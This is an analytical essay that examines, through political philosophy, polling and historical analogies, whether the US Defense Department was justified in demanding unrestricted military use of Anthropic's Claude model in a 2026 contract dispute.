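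In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. He answers that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it, by helping them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by relying on their own judgment. Its directives then replace many of the considerations they would otherwise have weighed.

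Under Raz's test, a government can have authority over one person but not another, or on one subject but not another. Most people do well to accept an official ruling on which medicines are safe, but a leading pharmacologist may not. In the 2026 dispute, the Department knows far more than Anthropic about the enemy and the battlefield, so the company should defer to it on those subjects. But Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, so it isn't clear that the company would judge the model's reliability better by accepting the Department's opinion. One democratic objection is that the test gives expertise too much weight, since citizens may be entitled to decide a matter together even if a specialist would decide it better.

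Robert Paul Wolff, the best-known philosophical anarchist, denied that any state is legitimate. He argued that an autonomous person decides for himself what to do, and so cannot have a general duty to obey the state's commands just because it issues them. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts this with Raz's account, on which deferring to someone with better judgement can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. An anarchist of Wolff's kind may still think murder wrong and favour stopping murderers, since he denies only that commands create duties regardless of their content.

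Robert Nozick took a position between the anarchist and the defender of state authority. According to Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, Nozick held that a state may permissibly claim a monopoly on coercion even if it has no authority and its citizens have no duty to obey. Force may be used to uphold some duties, such as the duty not to kill. An attacker forfeits his right against that force, so the state does not wrong him by stopping him. This justification does not cover most laws, which go well beyond such duties. To enforce those laws, the state needs authority or citizens who are obliged to obey, and Bader argues that neither is plausible without consent. Even without accepting all of this argument, a person can grant the state its monopoly on force and still deny that it may order anyone, including a military supplier, to work for it.

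### Authorising force and supplying its means

The state's monopoly on legitimate force concerns who may authorise force. It does not require the state to make the weapons, own the factories or employ everyone who carries a gun, and in practice the state usually does not.

Self-defence is the oldest exception to the state's monopoly on force. Locke thought that a man may kill a robber who attacks him, because the law cannot protect him in time and a lost life cannot be restored. Once the attack is over, he must go back to the courts. Modern states set legal limits on self-defence and treat anyone who exceeds them as an offender. Private security guards are similarly limited. A shop that hires a guard cannot authorise him to detain people when the law does not allow it.

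Arms manufacturers are an even simpler case. A company that designs and builds a missile acquires no right to fire it, and a government that buys the missile gives up none of its right to use force. If the manufacturer refuses an order, the government gets fewer missiles, but its right to use force doesn't change.

Private military companies come closer to breaching the state's monopoly on force because they supply people who fight. The monopoly survives as long as the state decides whether they may fight and can call them off. In June 2023 Russia nearly lost that control over Wagner, which it had paid to fight in Ukraine. Wagner's men seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow before their leader turned it back. Wagner threatened the Russian state because it commanded thousands of armed men. A supplier that merely refused to sell those men ammunition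 would not have posed that threat.

Privateers were private shipowners who armed their own vessels and captured enemy merchant ships under a government licence. Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant these licences, called letters of marque and reprisal, and forbids the states to grant them. The framers thus let only the national government authorise this kind of force, but expected private citizens to own the ships and guns. Capturing ships without a licence was piracy, but a captain who stayed in port usurped no power of Congress, even though the country lost the use of a warship.

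Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, argues that a world of states which monopolise violence is distinctively modern. According to the summary of the book in Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), mercenaries and quasi-independent merchant companies were accepted sources of force between countries until about 1900. Posthegemony (2006), in another account of Thomson's work, notes that states mostly approved and that some trading companies even had the right to make war. This history concerns force abroad, whereas Weber's definition concerns force within a territory, but it still undermines any suggestion that states have always needed to own the means of violence. It also gives reason for caution about leaving force in private hands, because states eventually chose to end the practice.

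Weber's account of how the modern state developed supports the Department's case better than his famous definition does. To rule by force, he wrote, a ruler must control both the people who carry out his orders and the material goods they need. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to war, so his lord had to rely on his loyalty. The modern state developed as princes took such resources out of private hands, until no official personally owned the money he paid out or the war machines he controlled. The Department could fairly argue that a government that depends on a company's model is back in the position of a lord who depended on his vassals.

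The comparison between suppliers and vassals fits some companies much better than others. Weber was writing about the state's own officials and fighters, and he added that capitalist enterprises follow quite different laws. A government owns the missiles it buys, whereas a lord did not own his vassal's horse. SpaceX was more like a vassal when it kept control of Starlink and decided where Ukraine could use it. A company that runs an AI service for the military on its own machines is in a similar position. Anthropic could not access the copies of Claude on the Department's networks, so it resembled a vassal mainly in being able to withhold later versions.

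### From the monopoly to a right to the tools

A monopoly on authorising force might nevertheless entitle the state to the tools it wants, on its own terms. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

1. Only the state may authorise the use of force in its territory.
2. A frontier AI model would help the state to use force.
3. Therefore the state is entitled to the model, free of any conditions that the supplier would like to attach.

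A monopoly on legitimate force does not by itself entitle the state to demand the means of force from whoever has them, or to set the terms. Only a court may send someone to prison, but a locksmith who turns down a prison contract has not taken over the court's job. Nor has one who will fit the cell doors but refuses to build a punishment cell. Even if the state could demand the means of force, that would directly affect only one of Anthropic's two restrictions. The other concerns mass surveillance, which may lead to force but is not itself physical force. Companies also do a great deal of surveillance.

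The premise comes from Hobbes, who wrote that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". The sovereign has the task of keeping the peace, so he may do whatever he thinks necessary for it. But a "right" can be either a freedom to act or a claim that puts other people under a duty. My right to defend myself means that I do no wrong in buying a lock or learning to box, but it does not oblige the locksmith to sell to me. The state's right to defend the country includes the freedom to buy, build and use weapons. Hobbes's inference from end to means also requires a claim that puts other people under a duty to provide them.

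Hobbes could ignore the difference because in his theory every subject has already authorised whatever the sovereign does, and property exists only by the sovereign's rules. Few people who invoke the monopoly today would accept the rest of his theory. In the same chapter, he gives the sovereign the power to decide who examines books before publication. He thought that command of the army and the power to raise money were inseparable from sovereignty, but he also listed powers that a sovereign could give away and still protect his subjects. One of them is "preemption in markets", the right to buy before other customers.

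A more limited premise is that the owner of a tool may not withhold it if the state cannot fulfil its duty to protect people without it. This is plausible, but it applies only when the state needs that particular tool, and that need changes with the market. The Department had no ready substitute for Claude in February 2026 but had moved to other models by October. The case would have been stronger if Anthropic had withheld Mythos. To override the supplier's terms, the state must also need the tool for the use those terms forbid. The military might need a model to analyse foreign intelligence without needing it for mass surveillance of Americans.

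Locke's remarks about military discipline suggest a limit to the usual reply that the government must judge what a war requires because nobody can know in advance. Locke observed that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not take a penny of the soldier's money. The power to command is absolute, but it extends only as far as the army's safety requires. This example gives an AI supplier limited support, since an AI model has more to do with winning a war than a soldier's savings have. Locke's rule for property that the state does need helps the supplier more. He accepted that governments are expensive and that everyone should pay a share, but held that taxes require the consent of the majority or its representatives, so a general cannot levy one.

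An emergency could also supply the missing justification. Even people who take rights seriously tend to accept that a rescuer may use a stranger's boat without asking if somebody is drowning. Bader describes two versions of this idea. In Nozick's, the state may override rights only to avert a moral catastrophe. In the philosopher Christopher Wellman's looser version, it may do so to protect people from serious harm if the burden on those it coerces is not unreasonable. Either might justify making a company keep supplying a model that troops already rely on in the middle of a war. But an emergency cannot justify a permanent policy, and Hegseth's demand for an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract was a permanent policy that applied in peace as well as war. An emergency power would guard against an interruption in supply, but Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

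The most promising candidate is a duty to assist. In Locke's account, people who join a political society give up the power to punish and also commit their own strength to helping the executive when the community calls on it. Conscription and jury service rest on an idea like this, and a company protected by the state's courts and armies can hardly claim to owe nothing in return. Unlike necessity, the duty applies even when there are other suppliers. It also covers the locksmith, who usurps nothing by declining to help secure the prison but may still have to help as a citizen.

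Locke, however, says citizens owe this help only "as the law thereof shall require", and the law has to come from the legislature. Hegseth's January memorandum was an instruction to the Department's officials about which contracts to sign, and it could not oblige a company to sign one. Congress did pass the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth also threatened to use, and an order within its limits would give the government a claim on Anthropic that the monopoly on force does not provide.

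## The argument from democratic accountability

Most of the Department's defenders in 2026 appealed to elections and had little to say about Hobbes or Weber. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, they argued, and nobody voted for Anthropic. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People whom voters can remove should make the decisions about military force.
2. A supplier that restricts the military's use of its product makes such a decision.
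3. Voters cannot remove a company's executives.
4. Therefore companies should not restrict the military's use of their products.

### The case against unelected executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, gave the fullest version of this argument. In a post on X that Stratechery quotes, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. His main point is that somebody has to decide what a rule's words mean, such as "autonomous" and "defensive" in a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence. Luckey asked whether it is defensive to protect an asset in the middle of an attack, or to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that sees the Americans as aggressors. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who disagrees with him, Luckey thought that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians raises such questions.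 Officials under an elected president answer these questions if the rule is in a statute or a military regulation, but a supplier has a say in the answers if the rule is in its terms.

Luckey also complained in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that if every supplier has its own rules, officers planning an operation must check it against five companies' versions of what is allowed. He went further in Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026), saying that he would sell to whomever the government told him to, and that any other position moves the country towards "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Anduril depends on the Pentagon's goodwill, but that doesn't affect whether he is right.

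Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made a narrower point. If the laws of an elected Congress do not settle what the military may do with Claude, then Amodei does, and Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Thompson shares some of Anthropic's worry about surveillance. He accepts that many apparent safeguards against it were really just the effort that spying used to take, which AI removes. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with this, and thinks that cheering on an executive who decides alone leads somewhere more despotic. (He also argues that no state can tolerate a rival power, which is a separate argument and does not depend on democracy.)

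Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the argument more carefully than Hegseth did. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), published before the break, he said that Congress should write bills, the president should sign them, agencies should write regulations and people should comply. On this view, a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" takes over part of that work. Michael said that he wanted guardrails too, provided they suited military work. As an example, he said that a flat ban on autonomous weapons might lead to deaths if a swarm of drones approached a base faster than people could react.

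The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. After Judge Lin's August ruling, its senior fellow Joel Thayer restated the institute's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer would thus let a company refuse government work altogether, which Luckey seems to rule out.

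### Terms that the government signs

The second premise is the weakest. If the Army rents a warehouse from an owner who forbids explosives, the owner controls only what happens in that warehouse, and the Army still decides where to keep its ammunition. Amodei said Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included the two disputed uses, so officials serving an elected president had bought Claude without those uses. Voters who dislike such a deal can blame the officials who signed it, and a secretary can end it, as Hegseth did in February 2026.

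The reply depends on the Department having another supplier, and a senior official admitted to Axios in February that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly. Anthropic's terms therefore made the two uses harder to pursue, and if replacing Claude were hard enough, the terms would have the same effect as a prohibition. In this case, the Department chose to accept the difficulty.

This reply does not refute Luckey's point about vague words, because even a term both sides have signed needs interpreting. However, a supplier does not have the final say on what its contract means. A court can settle a disagreement, and the Department could act on its own reading in the meantime.

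Removing the supplier's terms would not remove the vagueness either. The Department's own policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and somebody has to decide what is appropriate. Luckey could fairly answer that the Department's lawyers, unlike Anthropic's, work for people who answer to voters. That is a good reason for the Department to insist on precise definitions or buy from somebody else, but it does not make it undemocratic for a supplier to ask for the term.

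Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, thought the dispute was mainly about trust. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* quotes him as saying that Anthropic doubted the Pentagon would always use its technology appropriately, and that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would allow every relevant use. If he is right, better definitions would have helped only a little, because each side expected the other to read them in bad faith.

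The complaint about a patchwork of rules is sound, but it concerns administrative convenience rather than democratic accountability. A large buyer has good reason to want the same terms from every supplier, and may refuse to sign anything else. The same argument would apply if five suppliers had incompatible invoicing rules.

Luckey conceded to Axios that somebody could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies" by talking about it in the right way and not annoying the wrong people. This is hard to reconcile with his principle, or with his earlier statement on X that agreeing to such limits was "an untenable position that the United States cannot possibly accept". If tact would have been enough, the limits cannot have been incompatible with democracy. The Department's deal with OpenAI, which covers the same two subjects, suggests that the concession was nearer the truth.

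### Voters, Congress and the president

The first premise is reasonable, but voters have only indirect control over the people who make military decisions. The president chose Hegseth and Michael, and the Senate confirmed them. In a March poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 40 per cent of adult citizens wanted Trump to fire Hegseth and 29 per cent did not, but citizens cannot directly decide whether he stays. Voters cannot remove Trump at the next election either, since the Constitution bars a third term, although they can vote against his party. Much of their control over the military therefore comes through Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, raise armies and make rules for them.

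Michael's objection to policies that go beyond what Congress has passed also applies to the Department, because Hegseth, not Congress, required AI suppliers to accept every lawful use. Congress had also left gaps in the law on both disputed uses, so the Department was free to ask for those uses and Anthropic was free to refuse.

*Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reproduces a post in which Hegseth passed over Congress and left the matter to "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone". A letter from the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026), dated the day of the break, accused Hegseth of sidestepping congressional oversight with the ultimatum. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who shares Luckey's fear of rule by corporations, also noticed that Congress was missing. He pointed out that Congress has not even approved the Department's new name, though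 only Congress can change the legal name.

A defender of the Department might answer that a president who has won a national election is still closer to the voters than a company's chief executive is, and that somebody has to act when Congress is silent. That is often right in battle, because a commander cannot wait for a statute about every weapon. But the Supreme Court has rejected a strong form of the claim. When President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. Although the case concerned seizing property rather than refusing contract terms, it shows that winning an election does not by itself entitle a president to whatever a private company can supply, even in wartime.

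Congress's power is limited too. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), also decided in wartime, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections." A person who resists elected officials is therefore not always resisting democracy. But the American people adopted their constitution and judges enforce it, while a company writes its own usage policy, so constitutional limits on government do not give a company authority to add its own.

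Surveillance is more closely connected to the first premise than weapons are. Voters can remove officials only if they can organise, read and talk to one another without fear. A government with a detailed record of its opponents' movements and contacts could intimidate them or embarrass them before an election. Anyone who wants voters to be able to remove officials therefore has a democratic reason to want a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, though they may prefer Congress to impose it.

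People on several sides of the dispute would prefer that. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect the Pentagon to seek as much military capability as the law allows, and Anthropic to seek its customers' confidence. They argue that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on that use, and if it dislikes the government forcing companies to comply, it should strengthen procurement law. Stephanie Pell, a guest on a Brookings podcast, said her first reaction to Hegseth's ultimatum was that "this is a terrible way to make public policy".

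A law would be better than either side's terms, because it would apply to every supplier and voters could vote out the legislators who passed it. But Congress may take years to act, and in the meantime companies have to decide what to sell. Anthropic's refusal left Congress free to legislate in either direction.

### Resignations and execution drugs

If the argument works against Anthropic, it also seems to work against people hardly anyone would call undemocratic. Suppose an engineer at a missile company resigns because she thinks a new warhead is immoral, and her departure delays it. Voters cannot remove her, and she has put her own judgement above that of elected officials. If withholding work from the military counts as a decision about military force, the premises apply to her as much as to Amodei. Yet Congress itself exempted conscientious objectors from combat even while it drafted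 millions of other men.

Thayer's version of the argument avoids this result because Thayer accepts that a company or an engineer may walk away, and objects only to staying and setting conditions. But an engineer who will work on the guidance system but not on the warhead gives her employer more than one who quits, so it would be odd if her partial refusal were undemocratic when quitting is not.

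The best explanation for treating conditions differently from refusals is that once soldiers rely on a product, a new condition can hurt them in a way that a refusal at the outset could not. One respondent in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) made a similar objection, that Anthropic had taken $200 million and "can't say afterwards how this technology is to be used". By Amodei's account, however, the restrictions were there all along, and the Department asked for a change. The objection would be strong if Anthropic had added the restrictions after the Department came to rely on Claude.

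Execution drugs are a closer comparison than the engineer, because they involve companies, a government customer and a lawful use of lethal force. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it in 2011. It had planned to produce the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. That year the Danish company Lundbeck changed how it distributed the sedative pentobarbital to keep it out of prisons. In 2016 Pfizer imposed what amounts to a usage restriction, requiring government buyers of certain drugs to certify that they would use them to treat patients and not for any penal purpose.

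Elected legislatures had authorised the death penalty in these states, and courts had imposed the sentences. On Luckey's principle, Pfizer was overruling the voters. The states mostly treated the refusals as a supply problem and did not force the manufacturers to sell. They looked for other drugs, bought from pharmacies that mix their own drugs, and passed laws to hide suppliers' names. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. A person can support capital punishment, regret the delays and still think Pfizer was entitled to keep its medicines out of executions.

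The case also shows that Luckey's worry has some basis. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine repeatedly postponed executions from 2019, partly for fear that drug companies would stop selling medicines to the state for its patients if it used their products to kill prisoners. The legislature could have authorised another method, but until it did, the companies' refusal, and the fear of a wider one, helped to suspend a policy that Ohio's elected representatives had enacted. Opponents of the death penalty may welcome the result, but the same kind of pressure could suspend a policy they support.

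Drug makers sell medicines to heal people and never sought work in executions, whereas Anthropic sought military customers and allowed most military uses. Delay also matters more in a war than in an execution. A defence supplier therefore has stronger duties than a drug maker to give notice and help with the handover, but refusing to supply the government is still not making a decision on its behalf.

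### Wiblin's reply

Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts part of Luckey's case. He agrees that a government would rather not have its operations depend on its suppliers' moral qualms, and thinks this may have been a reasonable ground for ending the contract. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome the restrictions as a check on a less scrupulous successor. But the contract is a weak check because the successor can cancel it.

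Wiblin's main objection is that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" in two senses. The first is that elected leaders should run the government, and the second is that everyone else should do what those leaders want, even if they think it immoral. Most people believe the first, but the argument against Anthropic needs something like the second. Wiblin thinks a democracy must allow people to refuse to work on projects they oppose without facing crushing retaliation, whereas the governments of countries such as China and North Korea claim a right to make offers nobody can refuse.

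The appeal to individual conscience is convincing for a person but less convincing for a company. Any engineer at Anthropic who objected to the Department's plans could have resigned, whatever the company signed. When Amodei refused, he decided how everyone's work there could be used, including the work of employees who might have been glad to supply it without conditions. A right of individual conscience does not obviously include making that decision for other people.

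The number of possible replacements matters even more. If an engineer refuses to work on a government policy, the employer can usually hire another, and the policy goes ahead. If one of the few companies able to build a frontier model refuses, there may be no replacement, and its refusal may decide whether the policy happens at all. Elections are supposed to control power of that size, and its holder's sincerity does not make it more accountable. Wiblin's comparison with compelled labour fails to account for this difference, because it would protect a monopolist and a single worker alike.

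The answer is weaker when the supplier is harder to replace. The Department replaced Claude, so Anthropic's refusal had an effect more like the engineer's than the drug companies' in Ohio. If only one company could find the flaws in the country's software, as was perhaps true of Anthropic for a while with Mythos, it would owe the public more. It might have to give long notice, or keep supplying the government in an emergency. But if the reason for such duties is that unelected people should not hold this much power unchecked, elected legislators should define them in advance for every company in the same position, rather than leaving this to a defence secretary in the middle of a contract dispute.

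### What the polls found

Wiblin also cited polling, and asked whether it is really democratic to deny people a restriction they want their government to accept. Pollsters asked Americans to choose between companies and the military at least three times around the time of the break. Morning Consult conducted the earliest poll, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), for ITIF, a technology think tank.

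| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | For the company | For the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict use, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools "any way it wants" | 44% | 25% |
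| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | The company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US-made technology | 42% | 17% |

More people sided with the company in each poll, but the wording probably helped it. The Department asked for every lawful use, and "any way it wants" sounds much broader. No poll offered Thayer's position that a company may refuse to sell but may not attach conditions. Change Research offered a middle option, which 23 per cent chose. Some respondents who wanted something else said Congress should make the rules.

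Opinion also divided by party. YouGov (2026) reports that Democrats sided with the companies by 64 per cent to 10, while Republicans sided with the military by 47 to 24. In Morning Consult's poll, two days before Trump denounced Anthropic, 43 per cent of Republicans had supported company limits. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the drop from 43 to 24 per cent is what we would expect if many Republicans took their view from the president. In the Morning Consult poll, 56 per cent of the sample had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

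Views were firmer on weapons than on surveillance. In a survey of about 2,200 people published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, 73 per cent supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system could use lethal force. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 51 per cent opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. The same respondents split 45 to 44 in favour of military AI surveillance "for security purposes", a phrase that does not mention Americans. In an online poll of 1,251 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress (2026), however, 66 per cent said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data.

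People also answered differently when a question described a specific success. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. Most were wary of AI in war when the question described Anthropic's refusal and its blacklisting. When another question described how AI had helped the military identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group approved.

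These results make it hard for Hegseth to claim that the American people were on the Department's side, but they do not give Anthropic a mandate. If a majority in a poll could authorise the company's restrictions, a majority against them would oblige it to drop them. Nor did people back the restrictions out of confidence in the industry. Quinnipiac University's later poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in September that 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey by Anthropic itself, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

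## The argument that no state can tolerate a rival power

Several of Anthropic's critics argued that no state can let a private company grow strong enough to defy it, and that a company that seems to be heading that way should expect trouble from the state whatever its contract says. This argument does not depend on elections, since a king or a military junta would object to Anthropic's terms at least as strongly as an elected president would.

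### Thompson on law and force

Ben Thompson published the best-known version in Stratechery on 2 March, three days after the break and in the first days of the war with Iran. He begins with international law, which he calls fake. States sign treaties and argue about who has broken them, but no higher authority can make them comply, so each state can do whatever the others cannot stop. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Thompson infers that a few technologies are powerful enough to limit what even the strongest state can do.

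Thompson then takes literally a comparison Amodei made at Davos in January, that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, he argues, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI comes to matter as much as nuclear weapons, he says, Anthropic is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". In his view, either the company accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

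In an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show, Thompson extended the point about enforcement to domestic law. He said he pays his taxes because someone with a gun will eventually come to his house if he doesn't. Property rights depend on the same armed enforcement, he argued, so a company should not rely on them once it has frightened the government that upholds them.

This argument overlooks that force depends on belief in the law about as much as law depends on force. The man with the gun goes to the tax evader's house because his superiors sent him, and he obeys them largely because he thinks the law gives them the right to send him. Weber included legitimacy in his definition of the state for this reason. American officials are also used to obeying judges, and when Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, the government appealed. Thompson could reply that officials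 would stop obeying courts if the stakes were high enough. He may be right, but he would be guessing about a future crisis.

### Smith on private superintelligence

Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agreed with Thompson a few days later in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* and gave better grounds for the argument. If a private militia can defeat the state, he writes, the state can no longer make laws, defend the country or keep the public safe. No government lets a citizen own a nuclear bomb, because the army could not stop the owner from destroying a city. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Smith therefore sees a company's demand for full control of frontier AI as a demand for private nuclear weapons.

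Smith also argues from the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. If one company alone controlled such a system, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several did, their chiefs would be warlords, and the governments in Washington and Beijing would be reduced to "legacy" organisations. Smith concludes that any state will try to take control of frontier AI in some way as soon as the technology looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks AI companies can either try to overthrow the state or submit to it, and he recommends that they submit.

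Thompson mostly explains why officials would feel threatened. Smith gives everyone else a reason to care, since even people who don't like the government want someone to keep the peace. But his argument covers less than he suggests, because it concerns full control, while Anthropic was arguing about two uses of a model that the Department already had on its own networks. It also assumes that a superintelligence would do what its owner wanted. If it did not, moving it from a company to the government would not bring it under control.

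### Karp's warning

*Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a conference in early March that the government will nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry takes away white-collar jobs and also "screws" the military. He feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should take over the industry. Karp had a financial motive for the warning, though this does not make it false. Palantir builds other companies' models, including Claude, into the systems it sells to the Pentagon, so the feud threatened to cost it money.

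Karp expects state control to come through voters and legislators, which makes his forecast easier to check than Thompson's. The evidence so far is mixed. In the March polls more people sided with the companies than with the military, so refusing the Pentagon had not by itself turned the public against the labs. By the autumn, though, nationalisation had support on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) recommends the outcome Karp dreaded, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be left to hold while people's jobs and freedom are at stake.

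Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, answers in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for the government to manage or own the new technology. This pattern is a reason not to treat such calls as a sign that nationalisation is coming. But it doesn't show that the calls are always mistaken, and Congress did put atomic energy under government control.

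### From "will not" to "should not have to"

Thompson told TBPN that his essay "was not a normative article" and that he wished he had said so in it. He said that by "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. He also thought the supply chain designation was probably too broad.

Thompson's essay is harder to read as analysis alone. He tells Anthropic to align itself with reality, and adds that he does not want a San Francisco executive in charge. *What are you going to do, stop me?*, a post on the technology blog Birchtree, calls the essay "an argument dressed up as analysis", because a writer who offers a company only submission or destruction is in effect recommending submission. Each step of the argument can be read as either analysis or recommendation.

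| Step | As a prediction | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Law rests on enforcement | Rules that nobody enforces will not restrain the powerful | Whoever can enforce his will has the right to |
| AI may matter as much as nuclear weapons | Governments will treat AI companies as they would treat private bomb makers | Private control of such AI would be as wrong as private control of a bomb |
| A company that controls it is a rival power | Officials will see the company as a threat | Nobody outside the state should hold so much power |
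| The company must submit or the state will break it | The state will win | The state is entitled to demand submission |

Someone can accept every claim in the middle column without accepting any in the right-hand one. A friend who tells a shopkeeper to pay the gangsters who run his town may be giving wise advice, and is not defending extortion. If Thompson is only predicting, his conclusion is advice of this kind. It may show that Anthropic was reckless, but it cannot show that the company acted wrongly or that the government's actions were justified.

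Smith writes that you "cannot reasonably expect" any nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", to let private rulers of this kind emerge. "Expect" can mean either predict or demand, and Smith shifts from one meaning to the other. Nobody can expect a two-year-old to sit through an opera in either sense, because a two-year-old can't help it, but officials can choose what they tolerate. Modern governments put up with strikes, hostile newspapers and adverse court rulings that earlier rulers would have crushed, partly because people kept demanding it. Smith's better reason is that the state does things worth protecting, but that justifies only as much control as the protection requires.

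Thompson distinguishes predicting an action from approving of it when he writes about Taiwan. He argues that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons and the United States cuts China off from advanced chips, China's best move might be to destroy the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company on which American AI depends. Thompson lived in Taiwan for nearly two decades and obviously does not think China would be right to bomb it. He treats the danger as a reason for Washington to act carefully. By the same reasoning, the US government's likely anger was a reason for Anthropic to act carefully.

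Robert Wiblin makes a similar criticism in his reply to the charge that Anthropic was naive. He grants that Thompson may be right about how powerful people behave, but says Thompson slips from describing their behaviour into telling readers to accept it. Wiblin also reads Thompson as literally arguing that overwhelming might can make an action right. Thompson's essay does use the phrase "might makes right", but the interview suggests that he meant it as a description of how the world works.

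Wiblin didn't think it was naive to resist, either. He said on 25 March that a court would probably block the government's measures, perhaps before his video came out, and Judge Lin blocked them the next day. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September, and Anthropic lost its work for the Department. But neither of Thompson's two outcomes has happened. Anthropic has not accepted the "any lawful use" clause, Amodei still runs the company, and in November it was marketing its shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* Thompson can say that the real test will come with stronger models, but then his argument did not settle what Anthropic should have done in February.

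### What Congress did about the bomb

Both writers rely heavily on the nuclear comparison, and the United States has decided once before who should control such a technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed by Congress, set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Act made the Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and of all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers might make later. Nobody could build or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. The Act also revoked patents to the extent that they applied to such weapons, and anyone who passed on secret data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

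That is about as much control as Smith could ask for. But Congress imposed it by statute and on everyone, after deciding that the technology was too dangerous to leave in private hands. It promised just compensation to people whose material or patents it took. Companies could still run the Commission's plants under contract, and the Act told the Commission to support private research. The armed forces could not overrule the Commission. If officers objected to a decision, they could take it to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could take it to the president.

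So a state can claim a monopoly over a dangerous technology without destroying a company, an option missing from Thompson's choice between submission and destruction. Submitting to a statute that binds every company is very different from submitting to the contract terms of one defence secretary, though Smith might count both as submission. The US government could still claim such a monopoly. Porcaro notes that the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it seizes, including shares in a company, but hardly limits what it may seize.

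A similar law for AI would be harder to carry out, mostly for reasons Thompson gave in the TBPN interview. The Army had built the bomb during the war, so the 1946 Act largely moved plants, materials and secrets from one public body to another. Frontier AI began in private companies, and its cost helps keep it there. Thompson put the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and its government contracts at single-digit billions, so the labs can survive only by selling to everyone. If the government took them over, it would have to fund that spending itself or keep selling to their customers.

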